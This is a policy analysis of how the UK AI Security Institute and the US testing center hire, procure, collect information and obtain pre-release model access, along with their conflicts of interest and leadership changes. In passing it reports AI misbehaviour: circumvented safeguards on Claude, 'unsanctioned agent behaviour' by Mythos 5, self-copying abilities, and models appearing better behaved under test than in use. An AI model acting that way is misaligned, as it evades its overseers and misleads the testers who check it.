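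Starting small made the decision easier for a cautious Commission, because one bad appointment would have done limited damage and it could have refused to expand the scheme. The Commission has since extended the approach to other organizations, which it did not name. It issued ten class approvals in 2024–25, including one for Australians on secondment to Britain's nuclear submarine program and one for digital specialists on loan from outside government.

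The Civil Service Commission has not published how many people the institute hired this way or how long it took to hire them. The best partial record is its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), which covers about six months. It names 33 people across government, 15 of whom joined the institute. Those 15 include heads of testing and of alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended), a chief information security officer and several engineers. The list omits people on lower salaries and anyone whose name the government kept confidential, so the full number is probably higher.

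In August 2026 the Civil Service Commission (2026) began publishing monthly figures on how long it takes to handle requests for exceptions. The figures cover only the commission's part of the process. Candidates also wait for the institute's interviews and vetting, and the August 2026 advert listed six stages: an application, a screening interview, a take-home test, and technical, behavioral and leadership interviews. The institute seems unlikely to complete these in a week, even without the security checks. A week may be fast even for AI companies.

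The pilot probably did more to save time than to change decisions. In 2024–25 the Civil Service Commission considered 126 requests for new exceptional appointments at or above the director-level salary. It approved 114 as submitted and the other 12 in part. Departments may hold back weak requests, so these figures don't show that the Commission would approve any request. But if a good request nearly always succeeds, the main drawback of asking is the delay, during which a candidate can accept another job.

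The exemption also has a time limit. All 15 of the institute's appointments on the list were for 24 months, so those who started in April 2025 will finish in spring 2027. Keeping someone longer requires further approval. To make the job permanent, the department has to assess the person through a process that the Commission accepts as fair and merit-based. Two years may be long enough for a researcher who planned to return to a company, but it is short for someone leading a research program or moving a family to London.

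The Commission had given the larger allowance to the science department, and it is unclear whether the allowance moved with the institute when it transferred to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. In its 2024–25 audit of recruitment across government, the Commission rated the science department "fair" and the Cabinet Office "needs improvement", the lowest rating it gave that year.

### What the ordinary rules protect

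Patronage, the problem that open competition was meant to solve, is still a concern in Britain. In the summer of 2024, just after a general election, several civil service appointments made without open competition attracted attention. The Civil Service Commission then reviewed how departments had used their powers to make such appointments in July and August. It found fewer of them than usual and was largely satisfied, but departments had not fully justified some of them. It recommended that departments record how they found each person, why they could not hold a competition and whether there was a conflict of interest. *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026), the Commission's follow-up covering 70 organizations, found that 52% had fully adopted the recommendations and the rest had done so in part.

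Equal treatment is another reason for the rules. In the senior competitions that the Commission chaired in 2024–25, people from ethnic minorities made up 23% of applicants who gave their ethnicity, 12% of those on shortlists and 7% of those whom panels judged suitable. The figures do not show why the share fell, but they are a reason to keep protections such as name-blind sifting. They also show that formal competition does not guarantee equal results. Hiring by reputation could be worse, especially in AI safety, where many researchers already know one another and a good engineer outside that circle might never hear about an unadvertised job.

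Open competition protects less well against conflicts of interest. Some of the institute's recruits from AI companies may hope to go back, and the best candidate in a fair competition may still own shares in a company whose models the institute tests. The issue of shareholdings arose with Ian Hogarth, the first chair of the taskforce that became the institute. Whichever way it hires, the institute can address these conflicts more directly by requiring staff to declare or sell their shares, or by keeping them away from tests of a former employer's models.

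The pilot kept some safeguards. Candidates have to pass several interviews, the Commission limits the number and type of jobs, and the public can see the names of most of the highest-paid recruits. The two-year term also limits the harm from a bad appointment. But candidates lose the legal guarantee that anyone can apply and that the institute will choose the best applicant. Giving this up seems reasonable for a few dozen engineers, because a technical test gives independent evidence of whether someone can do the work. It would be harder to defend for policy advisers, whose ability is more difficult to test and whose political connections are more likely to matter.

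### The American rules

The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, so federal hiring rules apply to it. Federal agencies took about 100 days on average to hire someone in 2023, against a target of 80, according to the Office of Personnel Management. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that the government has too few specialists in AI security to respond to a national security crisis, and no way to hire outside experts and get them security clearances fast enough when one occurs. Its proposals cover short-term emergency service rather than permanent staffing, but a small testing center could have trouble with both, since testing a new model may suddenly require skills that none of its employees have.

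American agencies have some ways around the normal hiring process. Direct-hire authority lets them appoint qualified people without rating and ranking all the applicants when there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. In December 2023 the Office of Personnel Management granted this authority across government for several types of AI job. Agencies can also make term appointments, usually for up to four years, twice as long as the British appointments in the Class Approvals list. It is unclear how much the US center has relied on either route.

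Direct hiring, like Class Approvals, removes the competition between candidates but doesn't change pay or security clearance. Federal law caps pay for most federal professionals, and the cap was $195,200 in 2025. That is close to the UK institute's top salary at recent exchange rates, but it is probably less competitive because the center recruits in the US, where most of the leading AI companies employ their staff.

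At that ceiling, the center's whole allocation of about $10 million would cover 51 salaries, with nothing left for benefits or computers.

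## How do spending approvals, procurement and information rules slow the work?

Testers also need computers, outside specialists and information from companies. To get them, a public body must get the spending approved and follow the rules on choosing a supplier. In the United States, it sometimes needs permission to ask questions. Westgarth, who spent a year on secondment at the science department, which then housed the UK institute, gives the fullest description of the British approvals.

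### One proposal, nine approvals

According to Westgarth, a proposal needs the full set of approvals once it reaches about £5 million, though the threshold varies by department. That is roughly a twelfth of the UK institute's annual budget, so most of its contracts probably fall below the threshold, but a large purchase, such as £6 million of computing time for testing models, would exceed it.

The team's director reviews the proposal first, to protect the team's budget and priorities. Directors of other affected teams check that the project will not take their money or staff. The director general, who oversees several directors, chooses between their competing plans. Special advisers, the minister's political appointees, consider whether the project fits the government's promises and how it would look in the press. They cannot formally authorize spending, but a minister is unlikely to back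 something they oppose. The minister answers to Parliament for the policy.

The permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, has a more personal stake in the money because Parliament can call this official to explain whether the spending was lawful, affordable and good value. Some proposals also go to an investment committee, where lawyers look for grounds for a lawsuit, analysts test the claimed benefits and commercial staff examine the price and contract. Other departments protect their own budgets and responsibilities. The Treasury protects the government's overall spending limits, and Number 10, the prime minister's office, protects the prime minister's agenda.

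Each of these is worth protecting. Westgarth accepts that the state has limited money and attention, and that officials should have to show why their project deserves some. But he also notes that the Treasury has doubled in size since 2016, so more capable people see commenting on proposals as their job.

If each of the nine approvers independently approved 90% of proposals, only 39% of proposals would get all nine approvals. If each approved 95%, 63% would pass. For 90% of proposals to pass, each approver would have to approve almost 99% of them.

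The delays also add up. Nine two-week reviews take 18 weeks in sequence and two weeks in parallel. If one reviewer needs six weeks, the totals become 22 weeks and six. But parallel review can create extra work, because all nine offices would review proposals that the first might have rejected, and if one asked for a change, the others might have to read the proposal again. Ministers also tend to want the lawyers' opinion before they commit themselves.

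In practice, approvers often agree because they read the same business case and know what the minister wants. If they agreed perfectly, 90% of proposals would survive, compared with 39% if they decided independently. Approvers also ask for revisions more readily than they refuse. Suppose none of the nine ever refuses, but each has a 30% chance of sending the proposal back once, for two weeks of rewriting and a second two-week review. Every proposal would then survive, but the average one would take about 29 weeks. A count of refusals would miss this delay, as well as any proposals that officials abandoned because they expected a fight.

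A slow approval can have the same effect as a refusal. Westgarth describes funding that expired unspent while officials were still reviewing the business case. He gives no example involving the UK institute, so it is only an inference that the approval chain slowed its purchases.

### OpenBind

The project Westgarth describes in most detail is OpenBind, which produces data for AI drug discovery. Its researchers measure how potential drugs attach to proteins, so that others can train AI models to predict how they attach. The measurements come from Diamond Light Source, Britain's national synchrotron, which produces very intense X-rays. Early supporters included Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to design drugs, and David Baker, a Nobel laureate in protein design. The science department's Sovereign AI unit backed the project with up to £8 million, according to Diamond Light Source's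 *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium* (2025).

Policy, legal and commercial teams spent months questioning the business case. They asked why the department had chosen a direct award, which gives money to a selected recipient without a competition, and pressed the project's supporters to prove that it complied with subsidy control rules. Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a public body that helps a business on better-than-market terms must first satisfy itself that the help serves a public purpose, is no larger than necessary and does more good than harm. Competitors can challenge a subsidy before a tribunal, so a lawyer who approves one without careful checks takes a risk.

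These were reasonable questions, but Westgarth considered the project close to a "no-brainer". By his account, only Diamond could generate the data, so no one else could have won a competition. OpenBind also publishes its data for anyone to use (University of Oxford, *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model*), so it is harder to argue that the grant favored one company.

The delay was probably about six months at most. The team was building support a couple of months after the October 2024 Nobel Prize announcements, and the government announced the project on June 10, 2025. The approvals may have taken nearly as long as the first batch of results, since Harwell Campus, the science park where Diamond is based, reported that OpenBind later produced 800 high-quality measurements in seven months.

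Westgarth concedes that some of the scrutiny "definitely improved governance of the project", but doesn't say which parts. Westgarth wanted the project to go ahead, and the lawyers might describe the same months differently, so it is hard to judge how much of the delay was worthwhile.

OpenBind was a scientific project, and a safety body would face only some of the same questions. Paying the market price for computing time does not subsidize the seller, so subsidy control would matter more if the body gave grants to companies for safety research. The question about direct awards applies more widely, since a tester may need one particular firm when few others have the expertise or security clearances.

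### Buying help under American rules

The US center buys through its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases. A typical purchase starts with market research, in which the agency asks suppliers what they can do. The agency then advertises the purchase, invites bids, answers questions, compares the bids and chooses a winner.

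The law normally requires the agency to advertise a contract at least 15 days before it invites bids, and then to allow at least 30 days for replies. The agency can shorten both periods for commercial products and services. A losing bidder can complain to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide, and work on the contract usually stops in the meantime.

One purchase shows how these steps can stretch. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as the center was then called, went looking for firms to help it test whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It wanted suppliers to write test questions, probe models for dangerous abilities and run laboratory studies of how much AI helps non-experts. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) and related notices give the following dates:

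| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| November 13, 2024 | Replies to the market research due | – |
| April 22, 2025 | NIST advertises the purchase, with bids due May 9 | 160 |
| May 29, 2025 | Fourth amendment moves the deadline to June 17 | 37 |
| June 17, 2025 | Bids due | 19 |
| August 14, 2025 | NIST signs agreements with five suppliers | 58 |

The process took nine months, and legal waiting periods account for little of that time. NIST used simplified procedures for commercial services and expected to invite bids about a week after advertising. The longest gap, 160 days, came before the advertisement and included a change of president. In its first notice, NIST had justified the work by citing President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST may have had to rethink the purchase, so politics could account for much of the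 gap.

NIST used its first three amendments to answer suppliers' questions, so every bidder got the same information. The fourth changed the description of the work, among other things. Some of this was probably unavoidable, since NIST had never bought this service before.

The clearest evidence of a procedural obstacle is a warning in the May notice. NIST told bidders that it had not yet secured all the approvals it needed under Trump's February 2025 order on cost efficiency in federal spending. It could not sign an agreement without them, and it reserved the right to cancel. The order therefore created a new way for the institute's purchase to be blocked, which remained possible until at least May 29. It is unclear how long the purchase waited for those approvals alone, because NIST was also waiting for bids and then comparing them.

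The August agreements set terms under which NIST could order work for one year, with four optional extensions, but work would start only when NIST placed an order. This should make later orders faster, which is useful for a body that cannot predict which model it will have to test next. But NIST capped the total at $3 million, an average of $600,000 a year if it used every extension. The institute was already testing models for chemical and biological risks when it advertised for outside help, so the nine-month wait delayed that help but did not stop the testing.

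The process may also put off small specialist groups. In March 2025 NIST (2025) asked for suppliers that could help test models' abilities in software engineering and AI research, including sabotage and deception. It gave them ten days to reply and warned that they would need an active registration in the government's contracting system before they could win work, and that registering could take several weeks. A university laboratory or new nonprofit, unlike an established contractor, might not already be registered, although it could register while NIST prepared the formal competition.

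A year later the center wanted a company to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its behalf. In *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), NIST asked for a supplier that could support a new model within a few business days of its release. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reported that NIST moved the deadline from March 10 to March 16. NIST hoped to sign a contract by the end of June.

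The purchase takes nearly four months, which is long for a service measured in days, but the center has to go through it only once and could then use the service for each new model without another competition. NIST lists an evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, probably before any contract was in place, so the center also had some other way to run models. Suppliers had to meet strict security standards and keep all their equipment in the United States. These conditions protect the center's test material, but they may exclude some of the companies quickest to offer new models.

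Complaints about procurement are common across government. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) lists convoluted purchasing as one reason the federal government is slow to adopt AI, along with scarce talent, poor funding and old computer systems. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also says procurement rules make advanced AI tools hard to adopt. Both are mainly about agencies that want to use AI in their own work, so they give general reason to suspect that procurement slows the testing center too, but little specific evidence that it does.

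### Asking ten companies the same question

A testing body may want to know how companies protect their models from theft, or how often their AI agents misbehave. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an American agency needs clearance before it asks ten or more people or organizations the same questions. Congress passed the Act in 1980 to spare the public unnecessary forms and make the information agencies collect more useful.

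According to a Niskanen Center paper on the Act, the agency first publishes its plan and takes public comments for 60 days. It then revises the questions, sends them to the White House budget office and publishes a second notice, with at least another 30 days for comments. The budget office must decide within 60 days of receiving the plan. Approval lasts no more than three years, after which the agency has to start again.

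The two comment periods total 90 days, and getting through both generally takes four or five months. The average time from finished questions to approval is about nine months. Much of the extra time comes from reviews inside the agency before anything reaches the budget office. The Niskanen Center attributes these reviews partly to the "cascade of rigidity" that Pahlka describes. Some agency officials kept insisting on clearance for usability tests of forms and websites for years after the budget office had explained that such tests were generally exempt.

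The public seldom comments. Congress's audit office estimated that 7% of the 60-day notices from May 2004 received any comments, and the researcher Stuart Shapiro found a similar rate in 2012. The budget office's review can be more useful. It noticed that 95% of the safety reports truck drivers had to file recorded no defects, and the transport agency stopped requiring drivers to file those. But Shapiro roughly estimated that reviewers improve only a few hundred of the few thousand plans they see each year. The Niskanen Center recommends keeping the review but cutting the comment periods.

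The center needs clearance from the budget office to send the same questions to ten or more companies. There are fewer than ten leading American AI developers, so it could question all of them without clearance. It would need clearance to survey the much larger number of companies that build products on those developers' models, or to collect incident reports from them on a standard form. In an emergency, an agency can skip the comment periods, but the approval then lasts at most 180 days. An agency that expects to run many similar surveys can get one general approval in advance, and the budget office then reviews each survey within ten business days.

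The Act might also affect laboratory studies in which researchers give many volunteers the same questionnaire. The budget office has said that many kinds of scientific research are exempt or qualify for faster review, but a cautious lawyer could still hold up a study while deciding whether an exemption applies.

An agency can avoid clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act by publishing an open request for views. The US institute did this in NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), and the center did the same in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The agency cannot choose who answers such a request, and the answers may be difficult to compare. The companies with the most to hide can also choose not to reply. Clearance would not change that, because it lets an agency ask a question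 but does not oblige a company to answer.

We can only infer whether the Act has delayed an AI safety institution. Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology October 4, 2024* (2024), a page of official notices, shows NIST seeking clearance for a form that organizations fill in to join projects at its cybersecurity center. NIST used a similar form to recruit members for its AI safety consortium, so its lawyers may well have applied the same rule there. If so, the Act added a step, but NIST may have taken it early enough to avoid any delay.

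### Getting advice from outsiders

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency sets up or manages a group that includes outsiders in order to get its collective advice. Congress wanted to stop private interests from shaping policy in closed meetings. An agency that creates such a committee on its own initiative must consult the government's central committee office, announce it at least 15 days before filing the committee's charter, and choose members with a fair balance of views. The charter usually expires after two years unless the agency renews it.

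An agency must normally give another 15 days' public notice before each meeting. If the US center had called a meeting of outside experts on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the experts could not ordinarily have met until nine days after the UK institute published its results. The rules allow shorter notice in exceptional circumstances, and an agency can close a meeting to the public to discuss secrets. It can also consult experts one at a time, since the Act concerns advice from a group.

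The Act exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, so the center can avoid it by using only government employees. Its TRAINS Taskforce, for example, brings together specialists from several agencies to work on AI and national security. This is convenient for classified work, but much of the expertise on frontier models is in companies and universities. If the Act discourages the center from assembling those experts, the center may rely more on private conversations with individual companies, which are less open than the meetings the Act regulates.

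No documented delay supports that concern. The Act does seem to create administrative work. In 2022, NIST planned to hire the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, for a year to support a separate committee that advises the president on AI. A small testing center might decide that a committee was not worth the extra work, but that is a guess.

### Agreements to test the models

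The center needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model, which it gets through a written agreement. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) described the first two agreements as memoranda of understanding that gave the institute access to new models before and after release. Reich, a former adviser at the institute, said in the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that detailed agreements governed how testers got access and when they could share information about the results.

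NIST also uses cooperative research and development agreements, which let a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and research with an outside partner. It has signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to test AI systems while keeping data confidential. The law lets the head of the parent agency reserve 30 days to reject such an agreement or demand changes. The two sides may spend much longer negotiating secrecy and the ownership of results.

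The institute reached its first agreements with companies about ten months after the government announced it. According to Reich, it got its director only in February 2024 and its first technical leaders in April, about four months before the agreements. Hiring and money caused the delay before April, and there is no evidence that the law on research agreements prolonged the remaining four months.

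These agreements probably save time overall, because the center can test one model after another without negotiating each time. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Political change had also added paperwork, since the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect new instructions from the commerce secretary and the president's AI plan. NIST said it had drafted the agreements to be flexible enough for rapid changes in AI.

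Organizations that want to join NIST's wider AI consortium face a slower process. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), which launched the consortium, ruled out starting joint work until at least 30 days after publication. More than 280 organizations eventually took part. In May 2026, NIST (2026) removed "safety" from the consortium's name and invited new members. It expects to review applications about twice a year, and most successful applicants must then sign a research agreement. A laboratory that discovers a new way to test models just after one review could therefore wait about six months for the next, although the center could still approach it separately.

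## How did the UK institute come to move quickly, and what still limits it?

The UK institute has to follow most British rules on hiring and spending, yet it produced results early. By January 2025, a little over a year after its founding, it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). It had a head start because a prime minister had already persuaded AI companies to share their models.

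### The access deal

In May 2023, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street, and each agreed to let the government test new models before release. The testers would come from the taskforce he had set up a month earlier, modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit.

In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what that meant in practice. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. With the weights, testers can examine how a model works inside as well as what it writes. The companies refused. The weights are their most valuable property, and other governments might have demanded them too. Officials then realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and dropped the request.

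The models would run on the companies' own computers, so employees could in theory watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers typed no classified information into the models. To find out whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, they asked about a harmless one. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one. This method measures what a model can do, but not whether its safeguards would stop a malicious user.

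None of this required legislation, which saved time. But the companies remained free to decide how much access to give, and TIME reported that officials thought it more important to stay on good terms with them than to press for more access.

The taskforce became a permanent institute that November, with £100 million of public money. Ministers made it a directorate, an ordinary unit of the science department, but appointed an outside chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. It now has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing resources, according to the AI Security Institute. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it had more than a hundred technical staff that October.

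### Five explanations for its speed

Political backing best explains the institute's start. A prime minister could bring three chief executives together and ask them for a promise, which the director of a new unit probably could not have done. It is less clear how much backing the institute needed afterwards. Testing continued after Sunak lost office in the summer of 2024, but the institute still had direct access to the next prime minister, Keir Starmer, who made its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his AI adviser in August 2025. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) shows that she split her time between Downing Street and the institute and reported directly to him.

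Money may also help explain why the UK institute moved quickly. Its original £100 million was about ten times the American institute's budget and helped pay salaries that specialists would accept. But the American institute signed its own access agreements in August 2024 and tested models jointly with the UK institute. Its smaller budget did not prevent it from getting access, although it may have limited how many models it could test and how thoroughly.

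Irving, who joined from Google DeepMind, emphasizes freedom to operate. In *Reflections on AISI*, an essay about his two years at the institute, he writes that friction with the rest of government has in many ways fallen. He sees "something self-reinforcing" about success, because people who get results by doing things differently tend to receive more freedom. The Class Approvals for hiring followed this pattern. But this cannot explain the first results, because the institute needed some freedom before it had achieved anything. Sunak's support is the most likely reason it received that initial freedom.

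The institute also hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They already knew how companies build and test models, and they probably made it easier to recruit others. The other causes of the institute's speed also helped it hire, though. Irving lists access to very senior decision makers as one attraction of the job, and few candidates would have come for an ordinary civil service salary.

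Location could mean being inside central government, close to ministers and the intelligence agencies, or being in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Irving thinks the institute's work is sometimes good because it is part of government and sometimes because it is an independent research organization with talented people. If he is right, a well-funded nonprofit could do some of the same research. Being in London is also a disadvantage for an institute that recruits from American companies. Irving, for example, is leaving to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons.

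All these accounts come from people with some interest in the institute's reputation. Irving's essay is also a job advertisement for his post, aimed at experienced research directors. It gives no figures for how much friction there was or how far it fell.

### What a single success can prove

The UK institute shows that a unit inside a government department can recruit specialists and test frontier models, so this work does not require an independent agency. But because Britain provided the prime minister's support, the money, the freedom and the recruits at almost the same time, the institute's success does not show which of them mattered most. A government that copied the salaries without similar support from its own leader would not know whether it had left out the essential part.

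Changes over the institute's life are slightly more informative. The loss of early access in September 2026 showed that staff and money could not replace the consent of the companies and, it seems, of the US government. No government has taken away the institute's money or hiring freedom, so their importance has not been tested in the same way.

The next change will be more money. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the October 2026 Budget would give the institute an additional £120 million. That would raise its annual funding by about 60% if spread over three years, or almost triple it if spent in one. If the institute then tests more models, it will be hard to attribute the increase to the money alone, because the prime minister also began paying much more attention to AI that autumn.

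There is also no good public measure of the institute's speed. It does not publish how long it has access to each model or how long its tests take. It published its evaluation of Mythos Preview six days after the model was announced, which is impressive but only one example.

### What the tests have changed

In January 2025 TIME judged that the institute had not yet proved it could use its testing to make AI systems safer. Its test of Google's Gemini Ultra had found no significant new risks. A joint test with its US counterpart found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards on a version of Anthropic's Claude, but it was unclear what Anthropic did in response. Irving said the science was too weak for any evaluation to rule out all risks.

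The record has improved since then. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, though that count does not show how serious they were or how many the institute missed. The best evidence that the testing changes anything is that OpenAI, before releasing GPT-5, fixed the weaknesses the testers had found. OpenAI might have found some of them without help, but fixing a known route to a biological weapon is still a clear benefit.

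The AI Security Institute also measures how fast AI is improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and tracks simplified versions of dangerous skills, such as a model copying itself to other computers. Cyber ability has grown especially fast. According to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete by themselves had been doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, which means growth of more than five times a year.

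Ministers have used this work. On April 15, 2026, two days after the institute published its Mythos findings, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) warned companies that AI was gaining hacking skills that had previously required rare expertise. Later that month, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute. She planned to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Irving describes an earlier, less visible example from his first days at the institute, when officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024.

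Ministers can issue warnings and conduct diplomacy quickly and without Parliament. The institute's findings have not yet led them to impose a legal duty on the companies whose models it tests.

### Access by permission

The most serious limit has been access to models before their release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on June 16, 2026, that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations to have had both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it had shared with similar American organizations but not with the institute, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By late September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had refused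 the institute access for the second time within a month.

By October 12 the institute was testing the latest models again, as WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported. Testing had been interrupted for several weeks, and new models can spread widely in that time.

Needing permission may also affect what the testers say. Irving told TIME that in a purely voluntary system it is hard not to want to preserve good relations with the companies. Testers who hope to receive the next model have a reason to limit their public criticism of the current one. The institute published the embarrassing result about Claude's safeguards and later a report of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, which is some evidence that it resists this pressure. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has softened or withheld other findings.

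The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without anyone's consent, which partly gets around the problem. It found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute could therefore study roughly the same abilities in open models, but only months after customers had access to them in closed ones.

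Even when a company cooperates, the testers see only part of what its staff can see. In early 2025 the institute lacked the equipment, expertise and access to examine a frontier model's weights, and Irving thought some experiments were possible only inside the companies. The institute also has no right to know how a company trained its model. This matters because a model that has practiced on similar test questions may seem more capable, or better behaved, in tests than in real use. The institute says its partnerships give it privileged access to the companies' "development approaches", so it learns something about training, but each company chooses what to share. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the data company Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making such openness a condition of operating in the country.

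### Secrecy and a narrower remit

The AI Security Institute keeps many of its results private and may not disclose whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. It also says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives. Some secrecy is clearly necessary, but it means Parliament and the public have to take much of the institute's success on trust.

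Parliament has had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained that the institute left a July 2026 request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told the institute's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The institute moved to the Cabinet Office that July, which may explain some of the delay.

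Ministers can also change what the institute studies. When they renamed it in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They added a team to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child sexual abuse images, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said, though, that the institute's work "won't change".

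He was partly right. In his letter to Parliament, Kyle still listed dangers from the models themselves alongside misuse by criminals and hostile states. The institute has also continued to study how AI persuades people and how society can become more resilient, so it did not abandon social harms altogether. But bias fit naturally within the institute's founding paper, which included harm to society, and ministers could still drop it in a press release and could narrow the remit again just as easily.

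### Conflicts of interest

Before he became chair, Hogarth held a stake in Anthropic, one of the companies that the institute tests. He sold it, but he still had the friendships and professional ties that an investor in AI builds up, and those ties were part of the reason for choosing him.

The same is true of the staff. Leung had led a team at OpenAI, and one of the current research directors worked at Google DeepMind. Former employees may go easy on old colleagues. The main reply to this concern is that few other people know how to do the work. A government tester who used to work at OpenAI also has a weaker conflict of interest than one OpenAI still pays.

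People who shaped British AI policy have also moved to the companies. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* described his dealings with the company in office as limited, because he had met it once at a roundtable and perhaps at some large events. It found no suggestion that he had made any decision in expectation of the job. However, the roundtable, held on May 24, 2023, appears to be where he obtained the promise of access, so counting meetings understates its importance. But that promise gave the government something it wanted and placed a burden on the company, which is not what one would expect from a politician seeking a job.

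Matt Clifford, another former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to Narayan. Clifford then resigned from ARIA, and Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public roles and technology companies. Neither Sunak nor Clifford worked at the institute when he took his job at Anthropic, but their moves matter to it because officials who negotiate with a company may hope for a similar offer.

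The government has its own conflict of interest, which no sale of shares would resolve. It wants investment from the companies whose products it tests, and TIME noted that this gives ministers a reason not to antagonize them. On the day the government renamed the institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow.

### New leaders and a warning

The institute's leadership changed several times in two years. Oliver Ilott was director in November 2024. By February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*, the interim director was Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. By September, Henry de Zoete, a technology investor and another former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken over. At the end of that month, Leung gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons.

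Leung became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce, which is separate from the one Sunak set up in 2023. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) named the taskforce but did not explain what it would do. Irving was also leaving, so two of the people who had built the institute's research would no longer work there full-time. It is too early to know whether this has slowed the institute down.

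The institute still had the prime minister's attention. On November 29 its two directors sent him the warning that he read to Parliament the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that this had made recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, a much closer prospect. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported.

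Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he promised to seek an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The institute will publish details of proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The agreement would need American support to have much effect on the leading companies, but the Associated Press noted that in September President Trump had dismissed the idea of international guardrails.

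It is hard to say how much of this the institute caused. A cyberattack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes one commentator who thought it took both the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised" about AI. The institute had already been publishing alarming results for months. Its letter may have had more effect because it arrived when Burnham had to explain an attack to Parliament.

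### Plans for a law

Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce "binding regulation" on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2025 it had not introduced a bill. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion piece in LabourList, blamed the delay on competing priorities. The government has also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to go much further by creating a regulator that licenses developers and bans certain AI abilities, such as unauthorized self-copying.

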